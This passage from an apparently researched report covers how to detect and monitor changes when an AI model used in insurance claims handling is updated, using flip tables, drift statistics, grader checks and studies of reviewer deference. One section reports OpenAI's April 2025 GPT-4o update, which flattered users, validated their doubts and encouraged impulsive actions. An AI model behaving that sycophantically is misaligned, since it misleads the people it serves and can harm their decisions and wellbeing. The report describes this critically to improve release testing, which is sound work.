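The same version can give different answers to the same request, so some flips have nothing to do with the update. Suppose the model is right about a borderline claim in 70% of runs, both before and after an update. If the office runs each version once, it will see a flip 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and half of these will look like negative flips. The office can estimate how many flips are noise by running the old version twice. If 25 of the 1,000 claims flip between those two runs, a similar number of the 80 changes may be noise.

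Cacioli's paper, from April 2026, offers a more formal method. It adapts the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For language models, it works as follows:

1. The evaluator asks each version every question several times and records p, the share of correct answers to that question.
2. The evaluator repeatedly splits the runs into two random halves and measures how well the halves agree across questions. This gives the reliability, r, which would be 1 if there were no random variation.
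3. For each version, the standard error of measurement is SEM = SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of p across questions.
4. The evaluator combines the two errors: S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²).
5. The index for a question is (p_new − p_old) / S. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and a value below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

Cacioli applied this method to two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The questions covered physics, law, psychology and economics and came from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question.

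Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7% between the two Qwen versions. The index classified 306 questions as reliably improved and 254 as reliably worse, a net gain of only 52 questions from 560 changes. Qwen 3 was worse than its predecessor at law and better at the other three subjects, while Llama 3.1 was worse than its predecessor at physics. The Llama counts are less trustworthy because the paper reports 426 reliably changed questions in the full set but 591 in a subset of 952 questions.

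Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance could produce. The 254 deteriorations were below the resulting limit of 299, so by this check they could be due to chance. However, randomly reversing the direction of 560 changes would give almost exactly the same limit, so the check seems to test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, as McNemar's test does, and to provide little evidence about whether the individual changes were real.

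For the Llama pair, comparing single runs at temperature zero flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over repeated runs. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

The index probably counts too many changes on borderline questions as reliable. It uses one value of S for every question, 0.085 for the Llama pair, so a rise from four correct answers in ten to six counts as reliable (0.2 / 0.085 = 2.4). But for a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.22 by chance alone. Cacioli considers the single value conservative, because separate estimates for different levels of difficulty found even more reliable change. But an office that needs to judge an individual claim would do better to compare the two counts with Fisher's exact test, which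 doesn't assume the same value of S for every question. With ten runs per version, a fall from ten correct answers to five gives a p-value of about 0.03, while a fall from ten to six gives 0.09.

An office can limit the number of runs by running every claim a few times and then running only the changed claims another ten times under each version. It should judge those claims on the new runs alone, because it chose them for looking different in the first runs.

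### How incompatible updates affect reviewers

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be compatible or incompatible with what users have learned about the old version. They found that an update can make the AI more accurate but the team less successful. They define an update as compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. Developers can rarely track each user's expectations, so the compatibility score covers every case the old version got right, not only those where a user trusts the AI.

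*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter version of the same work, describes the experiment behind this finding. Workers recruited online decided whether objects in a game were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay to have the correct answer computed, which left them with no gain or loss. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so participants couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, only where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average.

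Each participant judged 150 objects. After the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for three groups:

- In one group, Marvin continued to fail on the same kind of object, but less often.
- A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares.
- The third group received an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects it had previously got right.

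Compatible updates improved the team's results. After the incompatible update, participants earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn where the new version failed. Their results eventually stabilised.

The effect could be weaker in a claims office than in this game, because handlers can read the file and may recognise a wrong recommendation on their own. But it could also be stronger, because Marvin's users learned the result of every decision immediately, whereas handlers get little feedback and could go on for much longer trusting the model where it is wrong.

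A later experiment suggests that changing the model's explanations affects reviewers differently. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked online workers to identify poisonous mushrooms or predict loan defaults with an AI's help. Halfway through, the AI's explanations changed to varying degrees, while all participants continued to receive the same recommendations. Participants noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable evidence that they accepted advice more or less often. In the loan task, where people had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust and satisfaction depended on how well the new explanations matched their beliefs. A survey of reviewers' trust after an update may therefore be a poor guide to how they use the recommendations.

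People also find it hard to judge whether an update has helped. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, analysed results from 280 people who corrected the moves of an AI agent in a simple grid game. After each round of corrections, most participants watched the old and updated agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. When both agents played on the board where the participant had made the corrections, participants judged harmful updates correctly only 42.0% of the time. When the researchers chose a board on which the two agents' scores differed most, participants were correct 72.7% of the time. Participants found the two kinds of demonstration about equally satisfying, so their satisfaction did not indicate which kind helped them judge updates.

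The participants weren't experts, and a grid game is much simpler than an insurance claim. Still, the result suggests that a claims office should show reviewers specific claims on which the versions differ. A flip table lists these claims. Showing only negative flips could make reviewers too suspicious of the new version, so the examples should include corrected errors in realistic proportions. The office can also use flipped claims to study whether reviewers share the model's errors.

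### Training for fewer negative flips

Ordinary training does nothing to preserve the old version's correct answers. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* reports a simulation in which a simple model trained on 200 hospital cases and another trained on 5,000 predicted whether patients would die. The second model was better overall, but it was right on only 40% of the cases the first model had gotten right. This is an extreme example because the first training set was so small.

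The researchers addressed this by adding a penalty to training. The usual training loss, L, measures how wrong the new version's predictions are. The revised loss is L + λD, where D counts the same kind of error again, but only on cases the old version got right. The weight λ sets the size of this extra penalty. In simulations of reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, raising λ at first made the new version more compatible with the old one, with little loss of accuracy. Further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

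At Apple, Echterhoff and colleagues developed MUSCLE, a method for organisations that adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of added weights. When the general model changes, the organisation first trains a new adapter in the usual way, then trains a copy of it further, one token at a time. This training moves the copy's probabilities towards the new version's where the copy predicts the correct next token, and towards the old version's where it predicts the wrong one. The finished system needs only the new general model and the copied adapter, so the organisation doesn't have to keep the old version running.

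For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, MUSCLE cut the negative flip rate from 10.27% to 6.10%, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.91% to 79.53%. The researchers suggest that the copy may have combined knowledge from both versions.

MUSCLE did less well when one version was far better than the other. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved only 3.41% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while Phi 1.5 solved 30.02%. With MUSCLE, the new version's accuracy fell to 26.99%, and its negative flip rate fell only slightly, from 2.01% to 1.97%. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 on HellaSwag, MUSCLE raised the negative flip rate from 3.09% to 3.33%. An organisation therefore has to test MUSCLE on its own task before relying on it.

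MUSCLE can also preserve old mistakes, because when the copy is wrong, training pulls it towards the old version even if the old version was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues see some value in this, because users already know the old mistakes. But if a claims model has been wrongly refusing late-report claims, and some handlers have started doing the same, the office will want that error gone. The researchers also warn that the method may carry over biases from the old version, but they did not test for this. A customer who reaches a model only through an API can't use MUSCLE, since it needs both versions' full token probabilities and the ability to train the new one.

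### Keeping the comparison valid

A reference set becomes outdated as the work changes. If the insurer rewrites its policy, some of the agreed answers become wrong, and a correct new recommendation may appear in the table as a negative flip. The set may also lack new types of claim. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on two sets, a persistent one to check whether the system still does what it used to, and a fresh one that reflects how the cases have changed. The office also needs to review the answers in the persistent set whenever its rules change.

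A reference set can also leak, meaning the model or the people who adjust it have already seen the answers. Engineers may rewrite the instructions until the model gets the claims in the set right, or a supplier may train the next version on data that includes them. The new version will then do better on the reference set than on claims it has never seen.

Running both versions on both sets can reveal a leak. Suppose the old version is right on 92% of the claims in each set, so the sets appear equally difficult for it. If the new version scores 94% on the persistent set but only 91% on 1,000 fresh claims, a leak is a likely explanation. But the new version might be weaker on recent kinds of claim, so the office should check whether its errors are concentrated there. The office can reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the agreed answers away from suppliers and holding back part of the persistent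 set from its own engineers.

All of this requires access to the old version, which may not last. Once the provider retires it, the office can't test it on new claims or rerun it on old ones to check whether an apparent flip was noise. Saved outputs help only with claims the office has already run, and only if it stored every repeated run with the instructions and settings used. The office should finish its comparison, including several runs of each version on recent claims, while both are available. If it uses a model name that the provider can redirect to a new version without notice, it should save such runs regularly, because the old version may already be gone by the time a test reveals the change.

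## Watching recommendations during and after a release

An office can release an update in stages and monitor the recommendations at each stage. This shows how the new version performs on this month's claims and what handlers do with its recommendations, neither of which a reference set of past claims can show.

### Shadow run, limited release and full use

In a shadow run, both versions score every incoming claim, but handlers see only the old version's recommendations, so a bad update does no harm yet. The office stores the new recommendations and compares them with the old ones to see how many of this month's would change, and for which kinds of claim. The run also exposes faults that a test on stored files can miss, such as answers that arrive too late at busy hours.

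A shadow run can't show how handlers will respond to the new recommendations. If the office treats final decisions as correct answers, the run can also make the new version look less accurate than it is, because handlers made those decisions after seeing the old version's advice. Suppose the new version corrects 500 of the old version's errors in a month, and handlers had accepted half of those errors. The office would then count 250 of the corrections as mistakes. If the new version recommends an action that affects later steps, such as requesting more documents, the shadow run covers only the first step, because nobody sends the request.

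In a limited release, handlers use the new version's recommendations on a small share of live claims. The office can now see how often handlers override it, how long they take and whether claimants complain. Assigning claims to versions at random gives the most precise comparison of recommendations, but each handler then sees a mixture of versions and can't learn the weak points of either. Assigning each handler to one version avoids this problem, but the comparison is noisier because handlers differ from one another.

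A limited release may take longer than managers expect. If 5% of 10,000 monthly claims go to the new version, it handles 500 a month. The office needs about 600 claims, or five weeks' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recommended refusals from 20% to 25%. An error that affects one claim in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring in the first month.

Once the new version is in full use, the office handles enough claims to reveal rare errors, and enough time passes for appeals to arrive and for handlers to change their habits. But no group still works with the old version. The office can partly make up for this by running the old version in shadow for as long as the provider offers it.

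### What to monitor

The quickest signals describe what the system recommends, while those that indicate whether it was right take much longer.

| Signal | Typical delay | Other possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each recommendation | Same day | A different mix of claims |
| Distribution of scores | Same day | A different mix of claims or a new document format |
| Missing or declined answers | Same day | Longer files or a software fault |
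| Rates for each type of claim or group of claimants | Days to weeks | Chance, if the group is small |
| Appeals | Weeks to months | Publicity or a simpler appeals procedure |
| Late outcomes, such as court rulings | Months to years | New law or a different choice of cases to pursue |

Scores can show a change before the recommendations do, because many scores can move towards the threshold without crossing it. The office should count declined answers, where the model gives no usable recommendation, separately from recommendations to refuse a claim. If the new version declines to answer on the hardest claims, its accuracy on the rest will look better than it should.

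Rates for each group matter because opposite changes can cancel out in the overall rate. Refusals could rise for theft claims and fall for vehicle claims while the overall rate stays at 20%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when it checked 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it in some runs.

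A change in these signals doesn't always mean the model has become less accurate. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that accuracy became more variable when its drift score left the normal range, but improved for some diagnoses. A high drift score is a reason to check a sample of cases against correct answers.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), widely used in credit scoring, summarises the change in a distribution as one number. The office sorts claims into k categories, such as bands of scores, and compares each category's share in two periods:

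PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

Here q_j is category j's share in the baseline period and p_j is its share now. The index is zero if the shares are identical. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

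These limits ignore the number of cases. Suppose the share of claims that the model recommends refusing rises from 20% to 25%:

PSI = 0.05 × ln(0.25 / 0.20) − 0.05 × ln(0.75 / 0.80) = 0.011 + 0.003 = 0.014

By the usual interpretation of the PSI, nothing substantial has changed, yet the model recommends refusing 500 more claims a month. With few cases, the office is likely to make the opposite mistake and see a change where there is none. If it uses ten equal bands and has only 100 claims in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

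The review cites work by Yurdakul and Naranjo showing that the PSI divided by (1/N + 1/M), where N and M are the numbers of claims in the two periods, follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. With 10,000 claims in each period, the office's PSI of 0.014 becomes about 72. Chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the change is clearly real.

The PSI is also sensitive to rare categories. If the new version makes a recommendation that the old one never made, q_j is zero and the index is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small category can dominate the total and cause a false alarm. It discusses an alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit but is less sensitive to change.

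### A CUSUM chart of weekly refusals

A small change can be hard to see in any one week but add up over several. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is designed to detect this. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and gives the formula as:

U_i = max(0, U_{i−1} + X_i − μ₀ − K), with U_0 = 0

X_i is this week's value, μ₀ is the normal average and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. Each week, the chart adds X_i − (μ₀ + K) to a running sum, U, and resets U to zero if it would become negative. It raises an alarm when U exceeds a limit, H.

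Suppose the model normally recommends refusing 20% of claims, with a standard deviation of one percentage point from week to week. The office decides about 2,300 claims a week and wants to detect a lasting rise of one point, or 23 extra refusals a week. It sets K to half that rise, 0.5 points, and H to 4 points. The results after an update are:

| Week | Refusal rate, X (%) | X − 20.5 | U |
|---|---|---|---|
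| 1 | 20.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 21.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20.9 | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 21.6 | +1.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 20.8 | +0.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 21.7 | +1.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 21.2 | +0.7 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no single week was two standard deviations above normal. If weekly rates are independent and roughly normally distributed, these settings detect a one-point rise after about eight weeks on average. An alarm that required a single week above 23%, three standard deviations above normal, would take about 44 weeks to detect the same rise. The CUSUM chart would produce a false alarm about once every six and a half years. Adding a second chart for falls in the refusal rate would halve that interval.

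Real data are harder to monitor because refusals may vary with the season and the office has to estimate the normal average. Choosing H also involves a compromise. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing whether clinical risk models treat groups of patients equally, tested three alarm limits on 48 data streams with artificial shifts. Stricter limits reduced false alarms but lengthened delays, and no limit detected the shift in every stream. The average delay excluded the shifts that each limit missed, which made strict limits look better than they were.

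A CUSUM chart can also track accuracy if correct answers are available. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used one to monitor the share of cancers an AI detected. In simulations, the chart gave few false alarms and detected changes with short delays. In a claims office, the correct answers may arrive too late for the chart to give an early warning.

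### Running both versions on the same live claims

A storm could trigger the same alarm as a changed model. The office can tell the two causes apart by running the old and new versions of the model on the same incoming claims.

Suppose the old version recommends refusing 20% of June's claims. The office switches to the new version on 1 July, a storm brings an unusual number of water claims, and the rate rises to 25%. The old version, still running in shadow, would have refused 23% of July's claims. The increase then has two parts:

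25% − 20% = (25% − 23%) + (23% − 20%)

The new model accounts for two points and the change in claims for three, but the split can depend on which month's claims the office uses. If the new version would have refused 21% of June's claims, the model's effect on those claims was only one point. Both estimates are valid, and the difference between them suggests that the versions disagree more often about storm damage.

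If the provider has already retired the old version, the office can still run the new one on June's stored claims and compare its recommendations with the saved ones. While both versions remain available, the office can plot the weekly difference between them on a CUSUM chart. A storm that affects both versions equally won't move that chart. To find out which version is better, the office still needs a flip table.

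The comparison can't separate a change in the claims from a change in how they reach the model. If a scanner starts to blur documents, the refusal rate could rise under both versions, and the office might wrongly conclude that more invalid claims were coming in.

### Checking an AI grader

Because correct answers arrive late, some teams use another language model to grade the system's outputs as they appear. If the grader changes, the quality scores can change even when the recommendations stay the same.

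Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three open models grade a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. A dashboard using that model would still show scores, but they would be almost useless for telling good work from bad.

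A newer grader can also be stricter. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the grader, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on the larger pool. If a claims office's grader upgraded automatically, the recommendations could seem to get worse overnight. The office should therefore pin the grader by keeping the same model version, instructions and settings for as long as it can.

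When an office has to replace its grader, Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 gradings on a varied set of cases that includes good and flawed ones. If the new grader gives most cases the same score or barely separates good cases from flawed ones, the office shouldn't use it. If the new grader ranks the cases differently from the old one, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs of one version, the office should regrade its earlier cases or keep the old grader. If only the general level of the scores has moved, correcting the scores may be enough. The rules gave the correct diagnosis for two later model changes, but the researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, and nobody has yet tested the procedure in ordinary use.

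A provider can also change a grader without notice. Li's method detects this by mixing live items with a fixed set that people have already graded. Changes in the monitored system can't affect the fixed items, so if the grader's scores on them move away from the human grades, the grader has changed. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed items, and one of them graded again for every five live items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed items, and one graded again for every 20 live items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

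Using too few fixed items can also lead a team to blame the wrong system. In another test, Li made the grader artificially harsher and left the monitored system unchanged. With the smaller set of fixed items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the monitored system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. Li used e-values to limit false alarms from repeated checking. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new observation, produced a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing changed.

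*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a grader's agreement with people may decline even if the grader stays the same, because the incoming cases have changed. The fixed items won't reveal this, so people also need to grade some recent cases. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check of about 300 explanations written for items in a catalogue. The check compares both the grader and each human rater with the majority verdict, so the grader isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. The grader's agreement with the majority stayed within the range of the human raters throughout a live trial, yet the people reviewing its work repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement figures didn't show.

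*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with an AI grader on randomly chosen cases. A rise could come from the grader, the clinical system or the mix of patients, so an alarm should lead to a review of all three.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic and would, for example, validate users' doubts or encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

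The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a limited release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company decided the positive results outweighed the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

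By Sunday, after two days of full use, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began rolling back to the earlier model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The limited release failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery can make people like an answer more. A claims office would make a similar mistake if it judged an update by how often handlers accepted its recommendations, because a version that told handlers what they already believed would score well. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns, even when the figures from a limited release look good.

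### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

The routing error in Anthropic's serving software began on 5 August 2025. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token. The load-balancing change on 29 August made the routing error worse, and the error peaked on 31 August at 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic deployed its main fixes between 2 and 4 September, although the routing fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

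Benchmarks, spot checks and limited releases to small groups had failed to reveal the problem. According to Anthropic, its tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints led Anthropic to the faults, but the complaints looked at first like normal variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only in late August.

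Chauvin and colleagues write that these faults went undetected for weeks despite the size of the peak, but for most of August the routing error affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests early in the month would have contained about eight misrouted ones, too few to lower an average score noticeably. Separating the results by server or user would probably have shown the error more clearly, because the same users kept reaching the wrong servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

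The three product changes behind the 2026 complaints took effect on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, and Anthropic reversed or fixed them on 7, 10 and 20 April. Tests of the first change had shown slightly worse but much faster answers, and the company misjudged whether users would prefer quality or speed. The second change contained a caching bug that went undetected in code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. The third change introduced new length limits, and the original tests of it were too narrow.

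Anthropic says it was able to find and fix these problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame, so customers could not count on a quick acknowledgement. She also cites Dave Kennedy, the head of a security firm, whose team measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security problems and completed tasks. This is one firm's estimate, but it shows that customers can collect evidence without waiting for the provider.

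Anthropic has promised to release changes more gradually and to observe them for a time before they reach everyone. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers.

### A mammography upgrade that changed an AI's results

An unchanged AI can also start making different recommendations. Researchers in north-east Scotland ran Mia, an AI that reads mammograms, on 55,916 breast-screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia recommends whether to recall a woman for further tests. The study was retrospective, so Mia's recommendations didn't affect anyone's care.

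At its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. The vendor supplied a higher threshold based on local images. The researchers plotted the monthly recall rate for each mammography machine and found a sudden rise on four of the five, at different times. The monthly rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the rise and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards.

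The likely cause was an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, which may have altered the images. Information stored with the images showed that each rise coincided with this upgrade. Mia's version number stayed the same throughout, so a log of model updates would not have revealed the problem. The human readers' results would not have revealed it either. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

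The vendor then set separate thresholds for images from the two software versions. On examinations the vendor hadn't used to set those thresholds, Mia's recall rate was 13.0%, and Mia would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening service had detected.

In a claims office, a new scanner or a redesigned form could have a similar effect. The office should record these changes alongside its model updates and chart the recommendations separately for each source of claims. A sudden rise in the rate for one source would suggest that the equipment or form was the cause, even if the overall rate barely moved.

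## Evidence that reviewers take on a model's errors

Researchers can distinguish error adoption from deference only by removing the recommendation and checking whether people keep making the model's mistake. Most experiments just count how many wrong recommendations people accept, so there is more evidence about deference than about error adoption.

### Deference to wrong recommendations

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could choose which suggestions would be wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats simulated reading experiments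 as a source of hypotheses, because people may behave differently when a patient depends on the result.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial AI that a radiology practice already used. Nine radiologists each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries), once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

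Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 such features (63%) as certainly not an aneurysm. When they could see the AI's marks, they did so for 7 of 30 (23%), and their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced radiologists gave this rating 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be chance. The three most experienced gave it 19 times under both conditions. Each group had only three radiologists, so one unusual reader could account for much of the difference between groups.

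The same AI also helped the least experienced radiologists. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, and readers at every level worked faster. A hospital that removed the AI to stop radiologists from deferring to it would lose these benefits.

Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. A reviewer can therefore act on an AI's recommendation without agreeing with it. A claims handler who accepted wrong refusals for legal reasons might still judge the same claims correctly in a blind review.

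#### The effort of correcting the AI

Reviewers may also accept a wrong recommendation because overriding it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. They scored each worker on seven figures, four of them wrong. Some workers only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the correct one.

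Workers who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This advantage disappeared after adjustment for workers' characteristics and time on the task. If a claims office introduced a new model and a form requiring a written reason for each override at the same time, the form alone could lower the override rate.

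Workers who had reported a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more of the wrong figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Neither did showing workers three wrong figures at the start, so a few early failures after an update may not be enough to make reviewers more careful.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many errors the AI's figures caused. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. Many workers probably didn't understand the definitions. On one table where the AI's figure was correct but hard to verify, only 21% of workers gave the right answer, which deference to the AI can't explain.

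#### The effect of the AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates education experts' trust in AI by changing only the named source of a score. Each expert reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, which the researchers attributed to an AI or to a person.

When the score was too harsh, experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective mark if the score was labeled as an AI's rather than a human's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Experts credited the AI with more ability and responsibility when its score was harsh, which accounted for over half of the label's effect.

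A claims handler might similarly find an AI's recommendation to refuse a claim more credible than one to pay it, but this experiment doesn't test that. An office can find out by measuring separately how much its handlers defer to wrongful refusals and to wrongful payments.

### Reviewers who resisted wrong advice

Reviewers don't always defer to a model, even in real jobs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline who used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff followed these less often than correct ones, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

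The staff had other information about each report, which may have helped them notice when a score didn't fit. A plausible mistake that a model makes consistently could be harder to catch than a technical fault. Even if staff follow wrong scores less often, they may still follow many of them.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists could be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women. For each mammogram, the researchers randomised whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI.

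This doubling may partly reflect the kinds of error the AI made. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse deposits of calcium, but only 21% of those about benign masses. If the AI made more of the easily recognised errors than the human first readers did, second readers would correct it more often even if they trusted both equally. Knowing the first reader's identity raised the reported correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. This is firmer evidence of scrutiny, because the researchers randomly assigned which second readers knew the identity.

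Greater scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, while they dismissed none that a radiologist had marked. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Across human and AI first readers, 233 of 446 initial errors remained after the second reading. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

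Preparation may explain why these radiologists were more sceptical than the inexperienced ones in the aneurysm study. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a summary of the AI's performance and common failures. Kim and colleagues began with five correct AI findings, partly to build trust in the tool. No experiment has compared these two introductions on the same task, but an office that shows reviewers only a new model's successes may be encouraging them to defer to it.

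### Errors that persist after the advice stops

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, directly tested whether people adopt an AI's errors. Participants examined images of fictitious tissue samples, each with 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark; for the other half, it was positive if most were light. Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

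The researchers then gave some participants recommendations from a simulated AI. It was always wrong on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and always right on the others. In the first two experiments, it made 10 errors in 60 recommendations. A control group judged the same samples without advice.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, participants with the AI misjudged about two of the ten critical samples on average, while the control group misjudged fewer than one. This showed deference, since the AI's wrong advice was on display. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also tested what happened after the AI was switched off. The table shows how often participants misjudged the critical samples.

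| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the error rate of participants who had the AI's advice was 29 points higher than the control group's. After the advice stopped, the difference fell to 13 points. By this measure, a little over half of the extra errors came from deferring to the advice, and the rest were errors that participants had adopted. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell after the advice stopped, and the small drop may have been due to chance.

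The third experiment also tested people who had first done the task successfully on their own. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI's advice appeared. A handler's good record before she works with an AI is therefore weak evidence that she will catch its errors.

#### Learned errors or slow recovery

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. Participants may have learned from the AI a new way of classifying samples, or they may have needed time to start paying full attention again.

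The pattern of errors suggests that people learned the mistake from the AI rather than became generally inattentive. After the AI was switched off in the second experiment, people who had used it misjudged 18% of the critical samples, which had 40% dark cells, but only 2% of those with 60%. The majority is equally clear in both kinds of sample, so general inattention should have produced errors on both.

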